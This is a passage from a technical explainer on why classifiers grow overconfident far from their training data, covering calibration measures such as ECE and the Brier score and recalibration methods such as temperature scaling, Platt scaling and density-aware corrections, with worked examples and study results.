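Also reporting how low the density is wouldn't fix this, because low density alone doesn't show that an input came from elsewhere. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the two sources are equally common. An input at −3 is rare among familiar inputs, but it is almost certainly familiar because it is about 3,000 times rarer among unfamiliar ones. An input at 1.5 is not unusual for the familiar source, but it more probably came from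 the unfamiliar one. To judge whether an input is unfamiliar, one therefore has to specify the other source it might have come from. Li and colleagues also point out that density changes with the units and coordinates used to describe the input, whereas a ratio of densities doesn't.

### Adding a "none of these" class

Suppose 1% of inputs belong to neither class, and L and R share the remaining 99% equally. Because we know little about the inputs in that 1%, we give them a broad density, such as a Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule then has three terms in the denominator instead of two.

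Close to the known classes, the probabilities barely change. At x₁ = 1 the probability of R is 0.879 instead of 0.881, and at x₁ = 3 it is 0.984. At x₁ = 5 it drops to 0.158, and "none of these" has probability 0.842. At x₁ = 10 the probability of "none of these" differs from 1 by about 2 × 10^-15. R is still about 500 million times more probable than L, but both probabilities are negligible.

The assumed 1% matters fairly little. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, "none of these" becomes more probable than R at about x₁ = 4.6. If only one in a million were, the crossover would move out to about 6.6, because a Gaussian falls so steeply that any broad alternative, even a very rare one, soon becomes more probable.

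A linear classifier can't reproduce this result with a third linear score. To score highest both far to the right and far to the left, "none of these" would need a steeper upward slope than R and a steeper downward slope than L, and a straight line has only one slope. The new class needs a curved score, or features in which the unfamiliar inputs all lie on one side.

The calculation also does not protect against unfamiliar inputs that fall among the familiar ones. At x₁ = 1, "none of these" has a probability of only 0.002, so a dog whose features fall among those of trucks would still be classified as a truck. A broad density represents ignorance about where unfamiliar inputs lie. If they tend to lie close to R, only knowing that would help. For models trained with an extra class, which a later section covers, Li and colleagues therefore warn that the "anything else" examples must represent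 the inputs the model will receive in use, which they say is often unrealistic for a self-driving car.

### Should a classifier always be unsure far away?

Doctors commonly diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. A classifier trained on patients with readings between 4 and 12 would be right to be nearly certain that a new patient with a reading of 25 has diabetes, even though the training set contains nothing like this patient. Diabetes makes the body fail to keep glucose down, and a worse failure produces a higher reading. Healthy people don't reach 25 after a night's fast. If confidence had to return to 50% outside the training range, the classifier would be less sure about this patient than about someone at 8, which makes no medical sense.

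A nurse might have drawn the blood from an arm with a glucose drip in it, a possibility that belongs under "none of these". How much it should lower the confidence depends on how often contaminated samples give a reading of 25, compared with how often samples from untreated diabetics do. The distance from 12 to 25 matters only through its effect on those two frequencies. A repeat test would usually show whether the first sample was contaminated.

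The same reasoning can fail with potassium. A normal blood level is roughly 3.5 to 5 mmol/L, and levels well above or below that range can disturb the heart's rhythm. If all the endangered patients at a clinic took diuretics that lower their potassium, a linear classifier trained there would learn that more potassium means less danger, and it would be right about those patients. For a patient with kidney failure and a level of 8, which is an emergency, it would predict safety with near-certainty. This is the case of unequal Gaussians. The safe patients form a narrow class and the endangered ones a wide class that surrounds it, but the training set contained only one side of the wide class.

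The potassium classifier could fit its training data as well as the glucose classifier fits its own. To trust a classifier's near-certainty beyond the training range, we need to know that the cause separating the classes keeps pushing the measurement in the same direction there, and that no other source, such as a faulty instrument or an unlisted disease, produces extreme values more often than the predicted class does. We can learn this from physiology and experience with the instruments, but not from how well the classifier fits the training labels. We usually have no such knowledge about a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, so the case for near-certainty on images far from the boundary is much weaker than for a single blood test.

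Without that knowledge, one can limit how strongly a remote input counts as evidence. Morrison and Poh tested a rule that caps the likelihood ratio at the point where adding a single misleading case to the data would make the system worse than one that always reports a neutral ratio of 1. With ten examples of each class, the rule keeps the ratio below 11, so at even prior odds confidence stays below 92%. The cap rises as the data grow. They found the rule arguably too conservative and disliked its abrupt cut-off, because a score far beyond the point where the cap takes effect should arguably still count for more than a score just at that point.

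## How is calibration measured, and what can the measures not see?

Researchers usually check a classifier's confidence by comparing it with outcomes on a test set. This works for inputs like those in the test set, but a linear classifier's confidence is most suspect on inputs unlike any in the test set.

### Two definitions of perfect calibration

With two classes, L and R, let f(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to R for a random input X, and let Y be the correct class. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

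P(Y = R | f(X) = p) = p

With more classes, researchers usually check only the confidence in the predicted class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration in this sense as

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

for every p. This is a weaker condition, even with two classes. Suppose a classifier predicts R with 80% confidence for half of all inputs and is right about 90% of them, and predicts L with 80% confidence for the other half and is right about 70%. Overall, 80% of its predictions are right, so its top-class confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the inputs to which it gives an 80% probability of R belong to R 90% of the time. As Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out, this can matter for safety, because the right action may depend on the probability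 of an unlikely but harmful class.

Both definitions average over a population of inputs. The same classifier can be calibrated on one hospital's patients and badly overconfident on another's.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Most classifiers rarely output the same confidence twice, so testers sort predictions into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if calibration is perfect and fall below it where the classifier is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

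Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 at a confidence of 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. It gets 48 of the first group right, an accuracy of 0.8, and 24 of the second, an accuracy of 0.6. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

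Suppose the tester replaces 5% of the test set with inputs that belong to no known class, and the classifier gives them all a confidence of 1.0, in a bin of their own. Every one of these predictions is wrong, so the gap in that bin is 1 and ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.107. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) formalises such mixed test sets by assigning the unfamiliar inputs to an extra class. The result depends heavily on the share of unfamiliar inputs. ECE would be 0.069 with 1% and 0.248 with 20%. With none, it stays at 0.06 however the classifier behaves on such inputs.

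Adding unfamiliar inputs to a test set can lower ECE. Suppose a classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.9 and classifies 95% of familiar inputs correctly, so its ECE is 0.05. Replacing 5% of the test set with unfamiliar inputs that it misclassifies with the same confidence lowers accuracy to 90.25% and ECE to 0.0025. ECE falls because the classifier's underconfidence on familiar inputs nearly cancels its overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

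### How ECE can mislead

Errors can cancel within a bin. If 30 of the 40 predictions at 0.6 had been right instead of 24, the classifier would be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, with an ECE of 0.12. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, so ECE would be zero. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such underestimates even with the usual 15 bins. Narrower bins hold fewer predictions and give noisier results.

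The choice of bins can also change which method looks best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) ranked methods using different numbers of equal-width bins and found an average correlation of only 0.37 between the rankings. With adaptive bins, which hold equal numbers of predictions, the correlation rose to 0.59.

A tiny change in the probabilities can change ECE greatly. Suppose a classifier gives R a probability of 0.501 for every member of R and 0.499 for every member of L, with equally many of each. With ten bins, the edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, and ECE for the probability of R is 0.499. With 15 bins, both groups fall into the same bin and ECE is 0. The exact ECE, which uses no bins, is also 0.499, although moving every probability by 0.001 to 0.5 would make the classifier perfectly calibrated. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a proof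 that such cases exist for arbitrarily small changes.

Smoother measures avoid these jumps. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) analyses the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible average of

w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))

where Y is now 1 for R and 0 for L. The weighting function w must stay between −1 and 1, and between any two probabilities it can change by no more than they differ. In the example, w can therefore differ by at most 0.002 between the two groups, so the smooth error is only about 0.0005. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) describes a related approach that replaces the bins with a smoothing kernel.

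Random variation biases ECE upward. If a bin holds 100 predictions, each with a true 80% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points on average. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, an excess in one bin doesn't offset a shortfall in another. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias grows as the true calibration error shrinks, so it matters most when comparing well-calibrated models. Corrected estimators reduce the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) also separates overconfidence from underconfidence, which ECE combines.

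Even with these repairs, a useless classifier can get a perfect calibration score. If half of all inputs belong to R, a classifier that ignores its input and always reports 50% is calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such a method as "well calibrated yet uninformative".

### Scores that also reward useful predictions

The Brier score penalises uninformative probabilities as well as miscalibrated ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For an event with true probability q and stated probability p, the expected score is

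q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on p, so the expected score is lowest when the stated probability p equals the true probability q. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The log loss, which logistic regression minimises, is also strictly proper. The average absolute difference is not, because if q is 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when p is 100%.

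The same algebra, averaged over many predictions, splits the Brier score into two parts. Here q is now the share of correct predictions in each group with the same stated probability. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the stated probability and q. The refinement part is the average of q(1 − q), which is low if the predictions in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

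In the example with 100 predictions and an ECE of 0.06, scoring each prediction as right or wrong gives a Brier score of 0.198, made up of a calibration part of 0.006 and a refinement part of 0.192. The classifier is slightly overconfident, but its confidences distinguish safer predictions from riskier ones. Giving all 100 predictions a confidence of 0.72, their overall accuracy, would remove that distinction, reducing ECE to zero but raising the Brier score to 0.202.

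Lane notes that this split is only useful if several predictions share the same stated probability. If all the probabilities differ, each group has one member, its observed share is 0 or 1, and the whole score counts as calibration error, so the tester has to use bins again. Language models that state their confidence in words are a partial exception. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they tend to round it to the nearest 5%, as people do.

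Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a two-class linear classifier puts an input on the wrong side with an absolute score of 60, the log loss for that input is about 60, while its Brier score cannot exceed 1. Log loss is therefore more sensitive to overconfidence far from the training data when the test set contains such mistakes. But Lane warns that a single mislabelled example can dominate the average log loss.

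Even a correct majority label can hide disagreement among the people who judged the example. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested small language models on sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people. One model's Brier score (lower is better) against the full spread of human judgments was 0.318 when its confidence was fitted to the majority labels and 0.265 when it was fitted to the spread itself. For everyday photographs, the difference was about 0.003.

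### How well calibrated are recent models?

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a model that reached the minimum with infinite data would be perfectly calibrated. In practice, some models have been overconfident and others underconfident.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image networks of the time were usually overconfident. Across image and text models, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. It reached 16.5% for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. In a variant of the 110-layer network, the error rate on held-out images kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while the log loss rose, much as it did in the experiment by Soudry and colleagues.

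That result no longer holds for newer image models. The 2021 study found that they were better calibrated, especially those without convolutions (layers that apply the same small filter across an image). *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three still newer designs tended to be underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ordinary test photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a better ECE of 0.038.

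This underconfidence made the newer models look better on shifted data. On a newly collected set of photographs, accuracy fell more than confidence. This raised ECE by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models but lowered it by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones, because the loss of accuracy offset some of their underconfidence. A lower ECE on shifted data therefore doesn't show that a model has responded well to the shift. Hekler and colleagues also found a different pattern on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks of every generation were better calibrated than transformers.

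Whether language models are overconfident or underconfident depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, in which the strongest models tested date from 2025, found overconfidence on logical reasoning and hallucination detection, but underconfidence on easier science and reading questions. The models' stated confidence varied too little with difficulty.

Measured calibration also depends on which number is used as the confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Letting them reason before answering usually worsened the calibration of their softmax probabilities, in one case raising ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But when agreement among repeated answers was used as the confidence, reasoning improved calibration in all sixteen comparisons.

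Some models from the summer of 2026 had an average confidence close to their accuracy on at least one task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick, tested in June, was overconfident by 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by 0.1 points, while Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 were underconfident by 0.8 and 5.7 points. These are differences between averages, like an ECE with one bin, so overconfidence on some portraits may have cancelled underconfidence on others.

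### What calibration leaves open outside the test population

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a distribution D, changing its outputs only for inputs outside D's support, whether all to 100% confidence or all to 50%, does not affect its accuracy, ECE, Brier score or log loss on D. A sample from D never contains these inputs, so even a larger test set from D would not reveal the change. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) makes the same point informally, but allows that better calibration might improve detection in some architectures.

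Gaussian densities never reach zero, so no region lies strictly outside the classes, but a weaker form of the argument still holds. If D produces inputs from some region with probability ε, changing the outputs there can change ECE by at most 2ε. In the running example with equal Gaussians, inputs with x₁ above 10 have probability below 10^-19, so no feasible test would reveal what the classifier does with them.

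A linear classifier uses the same weights to set its confidence everywhere, so its confidence is more constrained than this argument assumes. But the constraint doesn't prevent overconfidence, because even perfectly calibrated weights push confidence towards 1 far from the boundary.

Confidence can also fall by less than accuracy under much milder changes in the data. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image networks on subtypes missing from their training data, within broader classes they had been trained on. For AlexNet, an early deep network, accuracy fell by about 34 percentage points and average confidence by only about 7.

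### Calibration and detection can come apart

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs and have a poor AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of familiar inputs correctly. If it gives every input, familiar or not, a confidence of 80%, it is perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it instead gives familiar inputs 99% and unfamiliar ones 95%, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE on familiar inputs is 0.19.

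A classifier with a perfect AUROC can also be hard to set a threshold for. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives an example of two classifiers whose confidence is at least 0.9 on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the first classifier's confidence reaches 0.15 and the second's reaches 0.85. Both have an AUROC of 1, but someone who sets the threshold without seeing the unfamiliar inputs is far more likely to choose one that works for the first.

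In real systems, too, good calibration and good ranking don't always occur together. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, for example, was far too confident on random noise but still usually gave it lower confidence than real digits. *HalluScan* (2026) compared methods for detecting false statements by language models, which is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. The best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. Another had a worse ECE, 0.372, but a higher AUROC, 0.638.

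Calibration is also a poor guide to detection across large collections of models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 image models with 21 detection methods and found a correlation of only −0.17 between ECE and detection performance. Looking at each kind of training separately showed that even this weak correlation was misleading. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), adding a calibration penalty to training improved calibration on familiar data but did not help detection.

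Some studies find that calibration and AUROC worsen together, but their AUROC measures how well a model separates known classes. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026), every test setting with an AUROC of at least 0.94 had an ECE of 0.09 or less, and every one with an AUROC below 0.88 had an ECE between 0.18 and 0.37. *CRS-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between worsening calibration and worsening AUROC when medical images were corrupted. However, recalibration cut ECE by 54% to 77% in its main tests and left AUROC almost unchanged.

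## What do squashing and recalibrating the score change?

Recalibration can correct an overconfident classifier without changing its weights. Developers pass the classifier's scores through another function, which they fit on labelled held-out data. This often works very well on inputs similar to the training data. But it cannot lower a linear classifier's confidence on an input far from that data while keeping it high on a typical one, because the added function receives only the score, and the far-away input has the higher score.

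### Why the order survives

Suppose the probability of class R is g(s), where s is the score and g is a function that never decreases as s rises. If one input scores at least as high as another, its probability of R is at least as high. The sigmoid never decreases, and neither do the functions usually used to recalibrate a two-class model.

In the running example the score is 2x₁, so the inputs at x₁ = 3 and x₁ = 10 score 6 and 20. The sigmoid gives them probabilities of 0.998 and almost exactly 1. A function that approaches 1 more slowly, such as 0.5 + arctan(s)/π, gives 0.947 and 0.984. A hard cap at 0.9 gives both inputs 0.9. Any non-decreasing function gives the second input a probability at least as high as the first.

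Recalibration can reverse the confidence ranking of two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, because their confidences refer to different classes. For example, scores of 3 and −4 give confidences of 0.953 and 0.982, and adding 1 to every score swaps the two confidences. Two inputs with the same predicted label can't swap ranks if both keep that label. If the recalibrator only stretches or shrinks the scores, no two inputs swap ranks, so the AUROC and the false positive rate for detecting unfamiliar inputs don't change.

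The argument doesn't apply to a function that rises and then falls. The "none of these" calculation produced such a function, giving R a probability of 0.984 at x₁ = 3 and 0.158 at x₁ = 5. But that calculation assumed a density for the unfamiliar inputs. Held-out familiar data can't show where the curve should turn down, because they contain almost no scores that high.

Even a curve that turned down in the right place would give the same confidence to all inputs with the same score. The benchmark *CalArena* (2026) notes that a recalibrator has access to the classifier only through its predictions. For example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) both score 2, so no function of the score can distinguish them.

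### When the sigmoid rounds to 1

In exact arithmetic the sigmoid never reaches 1, so a higher score always means a higher probability. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so the computed sigmoid is exactly 1 once the score is high enough. In the common 32-bit format, this happens at a score s of about 17, where e^(−s) falls below about 6 × 10^-8 and 1 + e^(−s) rounds to 1. It happens at about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic and at about 6 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many neural networks use.

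In the running example with 32-bit numbers, every input with x₁ above about 8.5 therefore gets a confidence of exactly 1. No threshold can separate these inputs. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so the rounding can distort it in either direction. If a familiar input scores 18 and an unfamiliar one scores 40, the familiar input would lose the comparison on raw scores, but the tie in confidence gives it half a win.

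Testers can fix this by ranking the raw scores or by computing the remaining doubt directly as 1/(1 + e^s). At a score of 20, the doubt is 2.1 × 10^-9, which a 32-bit floating-point number can store because the format is much finer near 0 than near 1. Either method restores the original order, in which the far-away input ranks as more certain.

### Platt scaling

John Platt devised his method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores are not meant as probabilities. It replaces the plain sigmoid with

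q = σ(A·s + B)

The developer freezes the classifier, computes its scores on held-out examples, and picks the A and B that minimise the log loss. This is logistic regression with the score as its only feature. Scores on the training examples would be a poor choice because training has already pushed them apart.

Even held-out scores may be separable, and then A would grow without limit, just as the weights do in ordinary logistic regression. Platt therefore softened the labels. Instead of 1 and 0, the fit aims at

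(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive examples and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative ones,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of each. Suppose the held-out set has ten examples of each class, all at the class centres, with scores of 2 and −2. The targets are then 11/12 and 1/12, and the best fit is A = 1.20 and B = 0. With 1,000 examples of each class, A would be 3.45.

The softened labels limit the slope, but the confidence still approaches 1 far from the training data. With A = 1.20, the confidence is 0.917 at the class centre, as intended, but at x₁ = 10 it is within 4 × 10^-11 of 1, closer than before recalibration.

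Applied to a linear classifier, Platt scaling simply produces another linear classifier:

A(w·x + b) + B = (A·w)·x + (A·b + B)

The new boundary is parallel to the old one and the weight norm is A times as large. Everything already said about the score's growth along a ray still applies, as long as A is positive. (It would be negative only if higher scores went with fewer members of R in the held-out data, so that the classifier did worse than chance.)

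### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed an even simpler version for networks with many classes, which divides every score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The developer again picks T by minimising log loss on held-out data. The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy don't change.

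At temperature T = 2, the running example's confidence at x₁ = 1 drops from 0.881 to 0.731, but at x₁ = 10 it is still 0.99995. Dividing the score by T is the same as dividing the weights and the constant by T, so the classifier reaches each confidence level T times as far from the boundary. With T = 2, it reaches 99.9% at x₁ = 6.9 instead of 3.5. For any finite T, σ(s/T) still tends to 1 as s grows. As with weight decay, lowering the confidence far from the data also lowers it at the class centre. Keeping the confidence at x₁ = 10 below 90% would require T above 9.1, which would leave less than 56% at the class centre.

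On familiar data, temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error by fitting a single number. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it lowered the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method, which fitted a full matrix of weights to the 100 scores, raised the ECE to 0.255. It had about 10,000 parameters to fit and only 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling has a similar effect on later networks. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it lowered a 50-layer network's ECE from 0.042 to 0.011 on small photographs in ten classes.

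Temperature scaling can also raise confidence. Hekler and colleagues found that it cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, which had been underconfident, from 0.094 to 0.016. The correction used a temperature below 1, which steepens the slope for every input and so makes the model more confident about unfamiliar photographs as well as familiar ones.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Two older methods don't assume a sigmoid shape. Histogram binning groups the held-out examples into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of its examples that belong to R. A bin can have a smaller share than the one below it, so this method can slightly change the order of the scores.

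Isotonic regression chooses the bins and their values together. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose six held-out examples, in order of increasing score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method merges those examples into one bin and assigns it their average label. The fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

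Neither method has data beyond the highest held-out score, so both usually extend the last value. Confidence therefore stops rising, unlike with the sigmoid, but usually at a high value. In the running example with equal Gaussians, 500 held-out examples of each class and ten bins of equal size, the top bin covers everything beyond about x₁ = 1.85, and about 99% of its examples belong to R. Inputs at x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 2,000 therefore both get a confidence of about 0.99.

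Isotonic regression can be worse than a sigmoid, which always gives a confidence below 100%. If the highest-scoring held-out example belongs to R, it isn't merged with any example from L, so the last fitted value is exactly 1. Here the highest-scoring member of L would typically lie near x₁ = 2, and every input beyond it would get a confidence of 100%, although the true probability at x₁ = 2 is 98.2%.

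### What changes with three or more classes

With two classes, confidence depends on a single score difference, so changing the temperature can't change how inputs rank by confidence. With three or more, it can, because confidence depends on the top class's lead over every other class, and the temperature changes how much each lead matters. This table shows two inputs to a three-class model.

| Scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
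|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |
| 10, 7.8, 0 | 0.900 | 0.746 |

Raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 reverses which of the two inputs gets the higher confidence. At low temperatures, confidence depends most on how far the top score is above the second-highest, and that gap is larger for the first input. At high temperatures, it depends most on how far the top score is above the average of all the scores, which favors the second input.

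This is why recalibration sometimes changes how well confidence detects unfamiliar inputs, though usually only a little. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, applied five recalibrators to a network trained on 1,000 kinds of object and tested it on photographs of 200 other kinds. The AUROC ranged from 0.836 to 0.849, and temperature scaling scored highest. The reordering doesn't help with inputs far out along a ray, where the leading class's probability still tends to 1 at any finite temperature.

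### Recalibrated models on shifted data

Real shifts are usually much milder than a move to x₁ = 10, but a recalibrated model can fail on them too. Suppose fog moves the two class centres in the running example from ±1 to ±0.5 without changing the spread. The correct score is now x₁ instead of 2x₁, so the correct temperature is 2. The recalibrator was fitted only to clear-day data, for which the correct temperature was 1, so it still uses 1. Accuracy falls from 84% to 69%, while average confidence falls only from 84% to 80%.

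Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of this kind. They corrupted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested text and a model that predicts ad clicks. For the ad-click model, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. They fitted the temperature on clean validation data. The table shows the ECE across the corrupted versions of each test set, alongside the ECE of an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

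| Test data | ECE | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| | upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

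On photographs, temperature scaling was much better than leaving the scores unscaled, but its advantage shrank as the corruption grew. With ten classes, it cut the median ECE by 61% and the upper quartile by 37%. On the click data, it worsened both calibration and the Brier score.

Temperature scaling had mixed results on inputs with no correct class. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the ten-class photograph model on house numbers, the temperature-scaled version gave the least certain predictions of all the methods. On shifted text, temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty. Lower confidence on house numbers is desirable, but a temperature above 1 lowers confidence on every input, so this alone doesn't show that the model can distinguish house numbers from the photographs it was trained on.

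Newer models still have the problem. Hekler and colleagues tried four recalibrators on EVA, another recent image model that is underconfident on ordinary photographs. At the two strongest of five corruption levels, all four made its calibration worse, because they removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the loss of accuracy. Temperature scaling added 0.018 to the ECE at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth.

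Results on satellite images are similar. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models pre-trained on such images, temperature scaling barely changed one model's ECE under moderately heavy cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. Under heavier cloud, it raised the ECE but still lowered the log loss, which is a good reason to report both measures.

*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) kept one model fixed and varied only the test conditions. Recalibration hardly changed how well the probabilities discriminated between classes in any condition, as the order-preservation argument suggests. Temperature scaling tended to improve calibration, but the evidence was too weak to support a general claim.

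Reweighting can make the held-out data more like the data the model will meet, by counting examples for more if they resemble the new inputs, but it can't help with inputs far from the held-out data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), on recalibrating language models that grade answers, sets out two conditions for reweighting. The same input must have the same label probabilities in the held-out data and the new data, and the held-out data must cover the new inputs. Far-away inputs fail the second condition by definition. In the running example, ordinary held-out data have no examples at x₁ = 10, so no weighting of them can provide information about that point.

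Adding a small number of unrelated images to the calibration set can also improve calibration under shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different way of staining tissue. For single models, adding photographs of textures was the most effective step, and it worked with every recalibrator they tried. However, better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar data. This makes sense for temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for both. For ensembles, adding the textures made this trade-off worse, and recalibrating each member on ordinary data before averaging worked better.

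### Giving the recalibrator a second input

The order-preservation argument holds only if the recalibrator receives nothing but the score. If it also receives a measure of how unusual the input is, two inputs with the same score can get different confidences, and an input far from the training data can rank below one close to it.

How far confidence then falls depends on how fast the correction grows. Suppose the training data in the running example extend to x₁ = 3, and let d be an input's distance beyond that point. The table gives the confidence for a fixed temperature and for three temperatures that depend on d.

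| Temperature | x₁ = 3 | x₁ = 10 | x₁ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 + d, but never above 3 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1 + d | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.885 |
| 1 + d² | 0.998 | 0.599 | 0.505 |

The score grows in proportion to distance. If the temperature grows at the same rate, the confidence levels off, here at 88.1%. The confidence falls back toward 50% only if the temperature grows faster than the score. If the temperature has an upper limit, the confidence still approaches 100%, but at greater distances.

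Tomani and colleagues built a method of this kind, density-aware calibration. For each new input, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest training example (the 50th, for one set of small photographs) at several layers of the network. It sets the temperature to a constant plus a weighted sum of these distances. The weights can't be negative, so greater distance never lowers the temperature. The method learns the weights only from familiar held-out data, and a developer can then apply an ordinary recalibrator on top.

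The ECE figures are averages over clean and corrupted images. Adding the distances to temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.115 to 0.065 for VGG-16, an older network, on 100 classes, and from 0.045 to 0.035 for a 152-layer network on 1,000 classes. For a vision transformer, temperature scaling alone raised the ECE from 0.038 to 0.042, and adding the distances brought it back to 0.038. On the photographs of 200 unknown kinds of object, AUROC rose only from 0.849 to 0.855.

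This method doesn't fix far-away overconfidence either. It scales every feature vector to a standard length before measuring distances, so both the distances and the temperature have a fixed upper limit. Applied to the raw inputs of a linear classifier, it would give (3, 0) and (300, 0) the same temperature, because the scaling makes them the same vector and discards the length that raises confidence along a ray.

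Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, limited the correction on purpose. They worked on systems that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects for self-driving vehicles, and estimated how common each detected object's features were among correct detections in training. Their temperature is

T·(1 + γ·tanh(c·z))

where z measures how unusual the density is and c is fitted. It always stays between (1 − γ)T and (1 + γ)T. They wanted to keep outliers from causing overly large corrections. That is a sensible precaution if the density estimate is unreliable, but it rules out a return to 50% for remote inputs with very high scores.

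Adding density gave consistent but mostly small gains. On corrupted camera images, a version of ECE adapted to object detection was 0.130 without recalibration, 0.103 with a temperature for each class and 0.097 when the temperature also depended on density. Ordinary isotonic regression helped more, lowering it to 0.074, or 0.072 with density added. Density made more of a difference when the system was tested in a different city. For a system trained and recalibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, adding density to isotonic regression cut the error from 0.051 to 0.036.

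*Density-Softmax* (2023) multiplies the scores by the estimated density of the features. A Gaussian density falls far faster than a linear score rises, so their product shrinks to zero and the probabilities become equal. The paper proves that certainty falls as features move away from the training data. A recalibrator that uses only the score cannot make this adjustment because it lacks the density as a second input.

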